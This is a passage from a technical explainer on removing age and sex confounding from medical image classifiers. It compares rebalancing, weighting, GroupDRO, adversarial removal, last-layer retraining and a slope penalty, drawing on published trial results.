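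Chaibub Neto and colleagues used their shuffling test to check how many age bands were enough for participants aged 18 to 99. Two bands, split between ages 58 and 59, missed a fair amount of the confounding. Three bands missed a little, and five detected no more confounding than four. The right number for a dataset depends on how quickly both the disease risk and the recordings change with age.

The joint weight can also do without bands. Dividing its top and bottom by P(age) gives

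weight = P(diagnosis) ÷ P(diagnosis at this age)

An older healthy patient gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, as before. A developer can estimate the denominator with a logistic regression of the diagnosis on exact age and sex. Statisticians call the estimated probability of disease a propensity score and the method inverse probability weighting.

The weights depend on how well that regression fits the data. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues weighted the Parkinson's data, the confounding became weaker but did not disappear, whereas matching removed it. They suspect that the risk of disease did not follow the steady curve that a logistic regression assumes. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) reanalysed the same data and again found an association between age and disease after weighting, but not after matching. A more flexible curve might have worked. Comparing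 the weighted ages of the sick and the healthy is an easy way to check the weights before training.

As age bands get narrower, some cells end up empty. If a dataset has no healthy patients over 90, the weight's denominator is zero, and reweighting can't make up for the missing patients. The developer can widen the band and accept some confounding, or drop the sick patients over 90 and not offer the classifier for that age group. In the COVID-19 collections that combined healthy children with sick adults, entire age groups lacked one of the diagnoses, so only adding new patients would have helped.

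Nearly empty cells are almost as bad. The only healthy 92-year-old in a dataset might get a weight of 50, and a wrong label on that scan would distort what the network learns about the very old. Capping the weights limits the damage but leaves part of the link between age and diagnosis in place.

### What balancing does to the probabilities

The balanced classifier gives the same probability to everyone with the same sign, which is wrong for almost everyone in the original cohort:

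| Patients | Balanced classifier | Share actually sick in the original cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Older, sign visible | 75% | 92% |
| Younger, sign visible | 75% | 43% |
| Older, no sign | 25% | 57% |
| Younger, no sign | 25% | 8% |

A routine calibration check would miss this. Of the 500 patients with the sign, exactly 75% (375) are sick, and of the 500 without it, exactly 25% (125) are. The errors for older and younger patients cancel out, so only a calibration check within each age group would reveal them.

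If the link between age and disease is real in the clinic, the hospital can put it back afterwards:

corrected odds = classifier's odds × odds of disease in the patient's age group ÷ odds of disease in the balanced training data

The odds of illness in the balanced data are 1, so an older patient with the sign has corrected odds of 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, or 92%, and a younger one has 3 × ¼ = 3 to 4, or 43%. Both probabilities match the true figures. The same correction works for a clinic with a different mix. In a screening programme where 10% of older and 2% of younger people are ill, an older person with the sign would have a 25% probability of illness and a younger one about 6%.

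The correction assumes that the sign is as common among the sick as it was in training, and likewise among the healthy. It also assumes that the classifier's probabilities were accurate on balanced data, which developers should check because large networks are often overconfident.

At a threshold of 50%, the corrected classifier again labels every older patient sick and every younger one healthy. Removing age and then restoring it is still useful, because training on balanced data favors learning the lesion sign, and the influence of age becomes a separate number that a hospital can see, replace with its own figures or leave out. A doctor who plans to adjust for age without the classifier's help should get the uncorrected probability.

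Subsampling to equal cells can distort the probabilities further, because it sets the overall share of sick patients to half, whereas the joint weight preserves it. If only 3% of a hospital's patients are sick, a predicted probability of 75% from a classifier trained on equal cells corresponds to a risk of about 8.5%, before any adjustment for age.

### Networks that fit every training case

The arithmetic so far assumes a classifier that cannot fit all its training data. If a large network fits all of it, reweighting may stop having an effect. During training, each case changes the network in proportion to the case's weight times its error. Once the network has memorised all thousand patients, including the 200 exceptions to the age pattern, every error is close to zero, so even a case with a weight of 2.5 has almost no further effect.

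With logistic loss, the network's error on a case it gets confidently right is about e^(−m), where m is the size of its output z. Weighting one case four times as heavily as another therefore has the same effect as reducing its m by ln 4, about 1.39, and even a weight of 256 reduces it by only about 5.5. These reductions are fixed while m keeps growing with continued training, so they become negligible.

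Byrd and Lipton (2018) showed in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the effect of weighting can fade as a network trains. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, about as many as agreed when only the random start differed (78%).

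A penalty on large weights inside the network restored some of the effect because it keeps m from growing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't limit m and restored none of the effect. Removing images of one animal changed the predictions, but weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change.

The explanation comes from theory about linear models. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training on cross-entropy moves towards the boundary with the largest margin, which is determined only by the cases nearest to it. Reweighting doesn't move those cases, so it doesn't change the boundary that training approaches. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal account of this effect for deep networks.

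Discarding patients from the larger group works because it removes some of the cases nearest the boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) attributes the high error in the worst-performing group to the tails of the groups' distributions. The most extreme of 400 normally distributed values lies about 3.0 standard deviations from the average, and the most extreme of 100 about 2.5. A boundary midway between the extremes of two groups will therefore be too close to the centre of the smaller group. When the groups are equal in size, their extremes lie about equally far from their centres, so the boundary falls about midway between the centres.

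Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, but weights can also fail when they apply to cells, as in the wide networks of Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods on two image and two text benchmarks, none of them medical. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Training | Best result | Loss without early stopping or strong weight penalties |
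|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5% | 9.4 points |
| Cell-balanced mini-batches | 78.4% | 12 points |
| Subsampling to equal cells | 78.8% | 1.5 points |

Subsampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass instead of 33. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first, which makes sense when the smallest cell is large enough to train on. In data on a rare disease from a single hospital, that cell is often too small.

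Balancing only the classes gave 76.2% with mini-batches but 69.6% with subsampling, which was worse than no correction. Subsampling probably did worse because discarding patients at random can remove the few in the rarest cells.

The best results also depended on knowing which group each validation example belonged to, because developers use the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues made these choices by average accuracy instead, accuracy in the worst group fell by 17.2 points with balanced mini-batches and 10.4 with subsampling. A hospital that balances its training data but picks the network with the best overall score may lose most of the benefit.

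On one text benchmark, where the shortcut helped in only a small proportion of cases, balanced mini-batches reached 69.6%, compared with 78.0% for a method that shifts weight during training towards whichever group has the highest loss. The team suggests that complete balancing overcorrects for a weak shortcut, because it limits what the network can learn from the rest of the data. The link between age and diagnosis within a single hospital is often weak too.

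Later work explains why weights can still help when training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, the delay for rare classes grows with the square root of the imbalance. Weights remove this delay, but training eventually reaches the same solution with or without them, so their advantage disappears if training runs long enough.

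Weights also keep their effect when a developer retrains only the last layer, as long as that layer can't fit every case. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that the usual weight, the ratio of common to rare cases, is then too small. For two classes with normally distributed embeddings and a squared loss, the weight on the rare class that equalises the error rates is

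r + (r − 1) × δ ÷ (2π − δ)

Here π is the share of the rare class, r is the usual ratio (1 − π) ÷ π, and δ is the number of values in the embedding divided by the number of retraining cases. If 20% of the cases are rare and the embedding has one value for every five retraining cases, the weight should be 7 instead of the usual 4. When δ reaches 2π, no weight is large enough to equalise the errors.

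In this setting weighting beats subsampling, because discarding data leaves fewer cases per embedding value. When the classes are well separated (centres four standard deviations apart), their formulas give an error of 5.5% for the best weight and 9.1% for subsampling. This is compatible with the findings of Idrissi and colleagues, whose networks were large enough to memorise their training data. Together, the results suggest using subsampling, or weights with early stopping, when training a whole network, and stronger weights when training only the last layer.

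### When age and diagnosis are independent but the classifier still fails

Balancing guarantees only that the diagnosis and the chosen attribute are unlinked in the training data. The classifier may still use the attribute, depending on how the images were produced. Schrouff and colleagues built four datasets to show this. In three of them, the network had to classify handwritten digits as low or high, and the attribute was coloured noise. The researchers tested each network on data in which label and attribute were unlinked.

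| Structure | Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst cell | Readability of the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and attribute affect separate parts of the image | Skewed | 0.717 | 0.380 | 0.996 |
| The same | Balanced | 0.880 | 0.836 | 0.486 |
| The input determines the label | Balanced by label only | 0.558 | 0.092 | 0.690 |
| The same | Jointly balanced | 0.583 | 0.399 | 0.545 |
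| A second confounder is present | Jointly balanced | 0.647 | 0.555 | 0.665 |
| Label and attribute affect the same part of the image | Jointly balanced | 0.672 | 0.000 | 0.881 |

The first structure is the favourable one for balancing, which more than doubled accuracy in the worst cell. A medical equivalent is a dataset in which the disease causes a shadow on the lung, age thins the bones, and the healthy patients come from a younger population. The lung and bone signs are separate, and they are correlated only because of how the patients were chosen.

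In the second structure, the input causes the label. Schrouff and colleagues used product reviews, whose text determines whether readers find them helpful. A comparable medical task is to predict heart attacks from blood pressure and smoking in records where sex and heart attacks are linked only because of how patients were selected. Equalising the heart attack rates of men and women then gives extra weight to high-risk members of one sex, so blood pressure becomes linked to sex. Joint balancing made the review classifier fairer, but its accuracy on data like its own training data was 0.574, compared with 0.658 for the version balanced by label. For such tasks, Schrouff and colleagues recommend training on the unbalanced data with a penalty that makes the output independent of the attribute.

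In the third dataset, the label was also linked to whether a green cross appeared on the left or right of the image. Balancing the noise did not remove this link. A hospital would face the same problem if it balanced age while images of sick patients still came mostly from one scanner. Adding a penalty to make the output independent of the noise lowered accuracy in the worst cell to chance, apparently because the network then relied on the cross alone.

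In the last dataset, one colour appeared whenever the digit was high, the attribute was present, or both, so the other colour appeared only with low digits. In the test data, colour depended only on the attribute. A network that had learned to treat the second colour as a sign of a low digit would therefore misclassify every high digit in that colour, which is one of the four combinations of digit and attribute. That would explain why accuracy was zero for that combination but 0.672 overall.

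The relative width of the heart could cause the same failure, because both age and disease increase it. Suppose the heart looks wide in every training patient who is old, sick or both. In the training data, a narrow heart is then a certain sign of health, even after perfect balancing. If another hospital sees patients before the disease has enlarged the heart, the classifier will miss every young case. Here the penalty, which makes the output independent of the attribute within each diagnosis, did markedly improve accuracy in the worst cell.

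A hospital rarely knows which structure its data has, but it can learn something from how the model's errors change under different corrections. Schrouff and colleagues tried this on the hair-colour photographs. Balancing raised accuracy in the worst cell from 0.314 to 0.674, but sex could still be predicted with a score of 0.709. Pretraining on ImageNet raised worst-cell accuracy to 0.726 but did not clearly reduce the difference in error rates between the sexes, so a poor embedding was probably not the main problem. Adding a penalty while training on the unbalanced data reduced worst-cell accuracy to 0.146. The penalty should have worked better if shared features were the cause, so the team concluded that another confounder was more likely, although it found no strong one among the recorded attributes.

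## Trials of rebalancing against other corrections

Rebalancing changes the mix of patients, or how much each patient counts in training, and leaves the network unchanged. The main alternatives keep the skewed data and change the loss, the embedding or the last layer. Several teams have compared the two approaches on medical images, but what they call rebalancing isn't always joint balancing.

### Four alternatives

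Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the highest loss of any patient group instead of the average loss. During training it raises a group's weight while that group's loss is high. In the thousand-patient example, the best classifier has an average loss of 0.20 in the two common cells and 1.28 in the two rare ones. With the four cells as its groups, GroupDRO would shift weight to the rare cells until every cell had a loss of 0.56. All cells then count equally, as in joint balancing, and the classifier uses only the lesion sign. When the disease is harder to see in one cell, GroupDRO gives that cell more weight than joint balancing does.

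Adversarial removal trains the encoder so that a second head fails to predict age. Brown and colleagues did this by reversing the gradient from that head.

Last-layer retraining keeps the encoder of an ordinarily trained model and replaces the head. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new head to each of ten random subsets of held-out cases, with equal numbers from each cell in every subset, and averaged the heads' weights.

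Regressing the confounder out means predicting each image feature from age or sex with a linear regression and keeping only the residual. Linear erasure of an embedding uses the same arithmetic, but researchers usually regress confounders out of brain scans before they train a model.

### Closing an age gap within one dataset

Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC, including some with resampling, GroupDRO and two adversarial methods. In ordinary networks, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. GroupDRO and adversarial removal closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. Resampling narrowed such gaps in some settings.

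These results show what each method can achieve with well-chosen settings, not its average performance. The team plotted every network by its AUROC and its fairness gap, then traced the smallest gap available at each level of AUROC. A small drop in AUROC could reduce the gap considerably. They chose settings by the AUROC of the worst-off group, which requires knowing the age and sex of the validation patients.

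Resampling is harder to judge from this comparison because the paper describes it in one place as a remedy for underrepresented groups and in another as one for differences in how common the disease is. Only the second aim requires balancing age together with the diagnosis.

For "No Finding", the networks with smaller fairness gaps also had larger differences between groups in calibration error, which is the average difference between the predicted probability of disease and the share of patients who have it. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex. The balanced classifier for the thousand patients had the same problem, and correcting its probabilities for age brought back the gap in missed cases.

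### Testing at other hospitals

Networks with a high AUROC on MIMIC tended to have a high AUROC on images from other hospitals. Fairness carried over much less reliably. Of 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation between the fairness gap on MIMIC and the gap elsewhere, and three more had a positive correlation below 0.5. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, the correlation was 0.98, so a developer who reduces that gap on MIMIC can reasonably expect to reduce it elsewhere too.

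In one example from Yang, Zhang and colleagues, a network trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at rates that differed by only 0.1 percentage points on that dataset. On MIMIC, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women but only 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Correcting the network on CheXpert could hardly have prevented this, because there was almost no gap to correct.

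The team then took the network with the smallest MIMIC gap from each method and tested it on external data. Adversarial removal gave the smallest external gaps, averaged over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. This agrees with their finding about choosing the network whose embedding encodes the least information about the attribute. The reported p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ has the same flaw as the p-value for that finding.

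These trials also used a new decision threshold for each dataset. A hospital that keeps the developer's threshold could see quite different gaps between groups, because a small shift in one age group's scores can move many patients across the threshold.

### A penalty on the age trend

Kurian and colleagues changed the loss to discourage the pattern they had observed early in training, in which errors rose or fell with age almost in a straight line. After one pass through the data, their method estimates the slope of that line in every batch of 64 patients, separately for the sick and the healthy. It then adds the squared slopes to the loss:

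total loss = cross-entropy + 1.2 × (C₁ × slope₁² + C₀ × slope₀²)

The subscript 1 stands for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. C is the variance of the patients' ages divided by its largest possible value, so a batch of patients of similar age has little influence. The slope calculation also gives less weight to patients whose errors were far from the line after the first pass, which limits the effect of wrong labels.

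In the thousand-patient example, the best classifier has an average error of 0.66 for younger sick patients and 0.16 for older ones, and these figures are reversed for healthy patients. Both slopes are therefore about 0.49 in size, and C is 0.64. Leaving aside the weights for individual patients, the penalty is 0.38, which raises the classifier's total loss from 0.42 to 0.79. A classifier that uses only the lesion sign has slopes of zero and a total loss of 0.56.

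The classifier with the lowest possible total, about 0.52, still uses age, because squaring makes the penalty on a slight slope very small. Its weight on age is about 0.4 instead of 1.39. At a threshold of 50%, all its diagnoses follow the lesion sign.

Kurian and colleagues compared their method with five others on two chest X-ray tasks. The table shows the change in true- and false-positive rates per decade of age, expressed as a change in odds. Each figure is an average over three strengths of age shift between the training and test patients.

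| Method | Enlarged heart, MIMIC | Fluid around the lungs, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.3% | 17.9% |
| Age-uniform batches | 35.0% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial removal | 28.3% | 14.1% |
| Extra weight on early mistakes | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| GroupDRO | 28.6% | 14.5% |
| Slope penalty | 20.8% | 7.8% |

The slope penalty gave the best result on both tasks and lowered AUROC by only 0.003 and 0.002. Giving extra weight to patients whom a first network had misclassified lowered it by 0.028 and 0.036.

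The age-uniform batches contained patients of all ages in equal proportions without taking diagnosis into account, so age and disease remained linked. The poor result on MIMIC is therefore not evidence against balancing age and diagnosis together, which the trial did not test.

GroupDRO was limited in a similar way, because its groups were ten-year age bands. In the thousand-patient example, the best classifier has an average loss of 0.42 in both age groups, although it misses only younger patients. GroupDRO with age bands would change nothing, because neither group has a higher loss. It needs groups defined by both age and diagnosis to correct this kind of shortcut.

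Most of the corrections worked less well when the age shift was stronger. On MIMIC, the change per decade rose from 21.7% without a shift to 32.2% under the strongest shift with adversarial removal, and from 21.3% to 35.9% with GroupDRO. Ordinary training did about as well or better under the strongest shift, at 32.3%. With the slope penalty, the change rose from 17.7% to 23.5%.

The measure favours the slope penalty because both concern steady trends with age. The penalty also assumes that errors should not depend on age. If a disease is harder to see in younger patients, a network can flatten the slope by making more mistakes on older ones. The small loss of AUROC suggests this was not a serious problem here, but error rates for each age group would be better evidence.

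### Combining rebalancing with disentanglement

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* included joint balancing of sex and diagnosis in its benchmark. Sex correctly predicted the diagnosis in 95% of the chest X-rays used for training, and rebalancing repeated patients from the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis. The encoder produced only four numbers, two for detecting fluid around the lungs and two for recognising sex.

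Disentanglement penalizes statistical dependence between the two pairs of numbers. One version uses distance correlation, which measures how strongly patients who are far apart on one pair also tend to be far apart on the other. Another trains an extra network to estimate the mutual information between the pairs. The adversarial method instead used a single embedding for both heads.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting fluid in test patients with no link between sex and fluid, and in patients with the link reversed. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier predicted sex from the numbers meant to represent the disease, with 50% being the accuracy expected from guessing.

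| Method | AUROC, no link | AUROC, link reversed | Sex recognised | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial removal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Adversarial removal and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
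| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 23 min |

On these X-rays, rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement in diagnosis. Adding distance correlation raised the AUROC on the reversed test by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs, but it removed more of the information about sex. The combination helped more on retinal scans where the shortcut was an artificial filter, raising the AUROC on the reversed test from 0.90 to 0.98.

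Adversarial removal did much worse than rebalancing, and adding it to rebalancing lowered the AUROC on the reversed test from 0.84 to 0.72. Adversarial removal is difficult partly because sex and diagnosis almost coincide in the skewed data. A perfect detector of fluid would identify the sex of 95% of the training patients, so an adversary that penalizes any information about sex also penalizes the disease signal. Rebalancing removes this conflict, so the poor result of the combination is harder to explain, though it may be due to unstable training.

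The experiment favours rebalancing in one respect, because the skew was artificial and involved a single known attribute with two values. The embedding was also tiny, and separating sex from disease may be harder in one with a thousand numbers.

### Learning normal ageing from healthy people

An adversary trained to predict age can avoid penalising the disease signal if it is trained only on people with the same diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues took this approach to recognising HIV infection from brain scans, training the age head only on healthy people. HIV speeds up brain ageing, so apparent signs of age in a patient may be signs of the disease, while in healthy people they reflect normal ageing.

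In each round of training, the encoder and the diagnostic head first learn from a batch drawn from all participants. The age head then learns to predict age from the embeddings of healthy people. Finally, the encoder changes so that the age head's predictions correlate less with true age. After training, the correlation between true age and the age predicted from healthy people's embeddings was 0.12, compared with 0.95 for an ordinary network.

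Among people matched for age, balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of sick and healthy people classified correctly, rose from 68.4% to 74.2%. The network found 62.7% of the patients with HIV in the younger half of that group instead of 36.3%, and 76.4% in the older half instead of 65.7%. The fairness gap between the halves fell from 29.4 to 13.7 percentage points.

The classifier found some of the extra cases by flagging more people overall, which also increased false alarms. The balanced accuracies imply that the false-positive rate in the matched group rose from about 16% to 27%. However, the separate results for younger and older people imply a rate below 25% in each half, which is inconsistent with 27% overall, so the size of the increase is uncertain. All of these figures are also imprecise because there were only 122 patients.

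Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, had tested an earlier version of the correction on the same scans. The AUROC over all participants was 0.809 with the correction and 0.808 without it. A network trained to predict both HIV and age had the highest AUROC, 0.825, although its embedding depended most strongly on age. The patients in the test data were older than the healthy people, so using age raised the AUROC, and a developer who chose by that measure would have picked the most confounded network.

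That comparison also shows that an adversary's results depend on its loss function. The encoder is commonly trained to increase the squared error of the predicted age, but it can do this without limit by shifting every prediction by the same amount. The predictions still rise and fall with true age, so the shift doesn't hide age. A network trained this way had a balanced accuracy of 64.8%, below the 71.6% without any correction. Adeli and colleagues therefore used the squared correlation, which such shifts don't change and which can't exceed 1. Kurian and colleagues' adversarial method used squared error, so their trial may understate how well a better adversary could correct for age.

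The effect of the correction also depends on which group the adversary learns from. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues predicted sex from the brain scans of adolescents, with stage of puberty as the confounder. Among boys and girls at matched stages, balanced accuracy was 87.3% without a correction. An adversary that learned from everyone lowered it to 83.3%, while one that learned only from boys, who covered the full range of stages, raised it slightly to 88.5%. For adolescents in early puberty, the three figures were 79.5%, 74.1% and 87.8%, in the same order.

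The method still needs sick and healthy people of similar ages. Zhao and colleagues warn that no purely data-driven method can guarantee to remove the bias if everyone with the disease is older than everyone without it.

### Weighting against regression

Rao and colleagues compared weighting and regression on brain scans. In one experiment they predicted a score on a standard dementia test, and the confounder was sex. In the other they predicted age, and the confounder was the hospital where the scan took place. They trained on small samples in which the confounder and the target were linked, and tested on people for whom the two were not linked.

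One study compared four models. The baseline used the images alone, the second used images with the confounder regressed out, the third received the confounder as an extra input, and the fourth weighted the training cases to remove the link between the confounder and the target. No correction was more accurate than the baseline in both experiments. Regressing out the confounder slightly improved predictions of the dementia score but gave the worst predictions of age. Adding the confounder as an input reduced accuracy in both experiments.

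Weighting produced the same predictions as the baseline for three of the eight training samples in the first experiment and six of the eight in the second. This is probably because each model had more than 150,000 image features and at most 100 training cases, so it could fit every case almost exactly. In Rao and colleagues' formula, the weights only affect how much error is allowed in each case, so they have little or no effect when the model makes almost no error. Weights also have little effect in large networks that memorise their training data.

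Regression changed the predictions more, but it overcompensated. In the biased dementia samples, men had higher scores than women. The baseline's errors shifted in the direction of that bias, and regression shifted them in the opposite direction. Global erasure had a similar effect on the predictions for the thousand patients because it subtracted part of the lesion sign along with age.

Fitting the regression only to healthy people would avoid this problem in the example, as erasure within each diagnosis did. Rao and colleagues mention that Alzheimer's researchers often do so, but they fitted their own regression to everyone because that requires fewer assumptions. Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea inside a neural network by training their adversary only on healthy people.

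The clearest result was that every model, including the baseline, did better when trained on an equally large sample without the link. With a hundred scans, recruiting comparable groups helped more than any correction applied afterwards.

### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining needs only a small balanced set of patients and little computing time. Kirichenko and colleagues report that it reached 92.9% accuracy in the worst group on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, compared with 91.4% for GroupDRO, 89.1% for subsampling and 74.9% for ordinary training. On the hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% for retraining, 88.9% for GroupDRO, 85.6% for subsampling and 46.9% for ordinary training. GroupDRO needs a group label for every training image, whereas retraining needs group labels only for the held-out images.

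Balancing the diagnosis alone can be enough, but only if the held-out data are free of the link between diagnosis and age or sex. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) found that, for the bird photographs, retraining on equal numbers from each class nearly matched retraining on equal numbers from each cell. In the standard held-out set, half the birds of each kind appear on water and half on land, so balancing the classes also balances the cells. Patients held out from a hospital's own records, however, usually have the same link between age and diagnosis as the rest. The study still found that retraining could help considerably when only a small proportion of the held-out cases came from the worst group.

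The method has worked less convincingly on medical images. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied it to images of skin lesions, with coloured patches on the skin as the shortcut. Nearly half the benign training images contained a patch, while none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images to make a balanced retraining set of 240 images.

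| Images | Correct before retraining | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Much of the improvement in the first row resembles the effect of changing the classifier's threshold. Among images without a patch, sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points, but the false-positive rate rose by 17, so balanced accuracy rose only from 79% to 82%. Benign images far outnumbered malignant ones in the original training data but not in the retraining set, which would make the new head more likely to call a lesion malignant.

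Le and colleagues also found that some features the new head used responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images with one. A new head can drop a feature that represents only the patch, but it can't separate the patch from the lesion within a single feature. Age and disease could share features in the same way, since both widen the heart.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) gives some more direct evidence on age and sex. It replaced the head of a CheXpert network with a set of decision trees, which reduced bias by sex, age and race. Combining the trees with active learning, which selects the most informative cases for training, reduced bias most, on both CheXpert and MIMIC. Replacing the original head with a logistic regression also reduced bias by sex and age, but was less effective for race.

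*Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports less benefit from the standard corrections. Training on balanced data did not reduce the sex or age gap on one collection, or the sex gap on another. Adversarial removal reduced the age gap on the first collection but neither sex gap. However, the study measured gaps in AUROC, which a correction can leave unchanged even if it equalises the rate of missed cases between groups.

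### Whether to remove age altogether

The best argument for removing all information about age from a network is that the link between age and disease varies between hospitals. A network that doesn't use age can't apply one hospital's link at another. The external tests by Yang, Zhang and colleagues support this, since the methods and networks that retained the least information about the patients had the smallest gaps on average.

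Kurian and colleagues object to making a network strictly invariant to age, arguing that age contains medical information that can help it interpret a scan. Brown and colleagues' results for "Abnormal" suggested the same. In Kurian and colleagues' trial, adversarial removal lost its advantage as the age shift grew.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues don't recommend removing demographic information in every case. If an attribute directly causes disease, they want the model's reliance on it to match its true effect, and they leave the decision on indirect links to whoever deploys the model. They also warn that forcing error rates to be equal across groups can reduce performance for every group.

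The two trials are less contradictory than they seem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested on different hospitals and averaged over age, sex and race, while Kurian and colleagues changed only the patients' ages and used an adversary prone to instability. Neither result shows that removing age is generally right or wrong.

Much of the conflict disappears if the developer removes only the link between age and diagnosis and the hospital then adds its own age-specific risks to the output. None of these trials compared that two-step approach with a network that learns the age risks directly from each hospital's patients.
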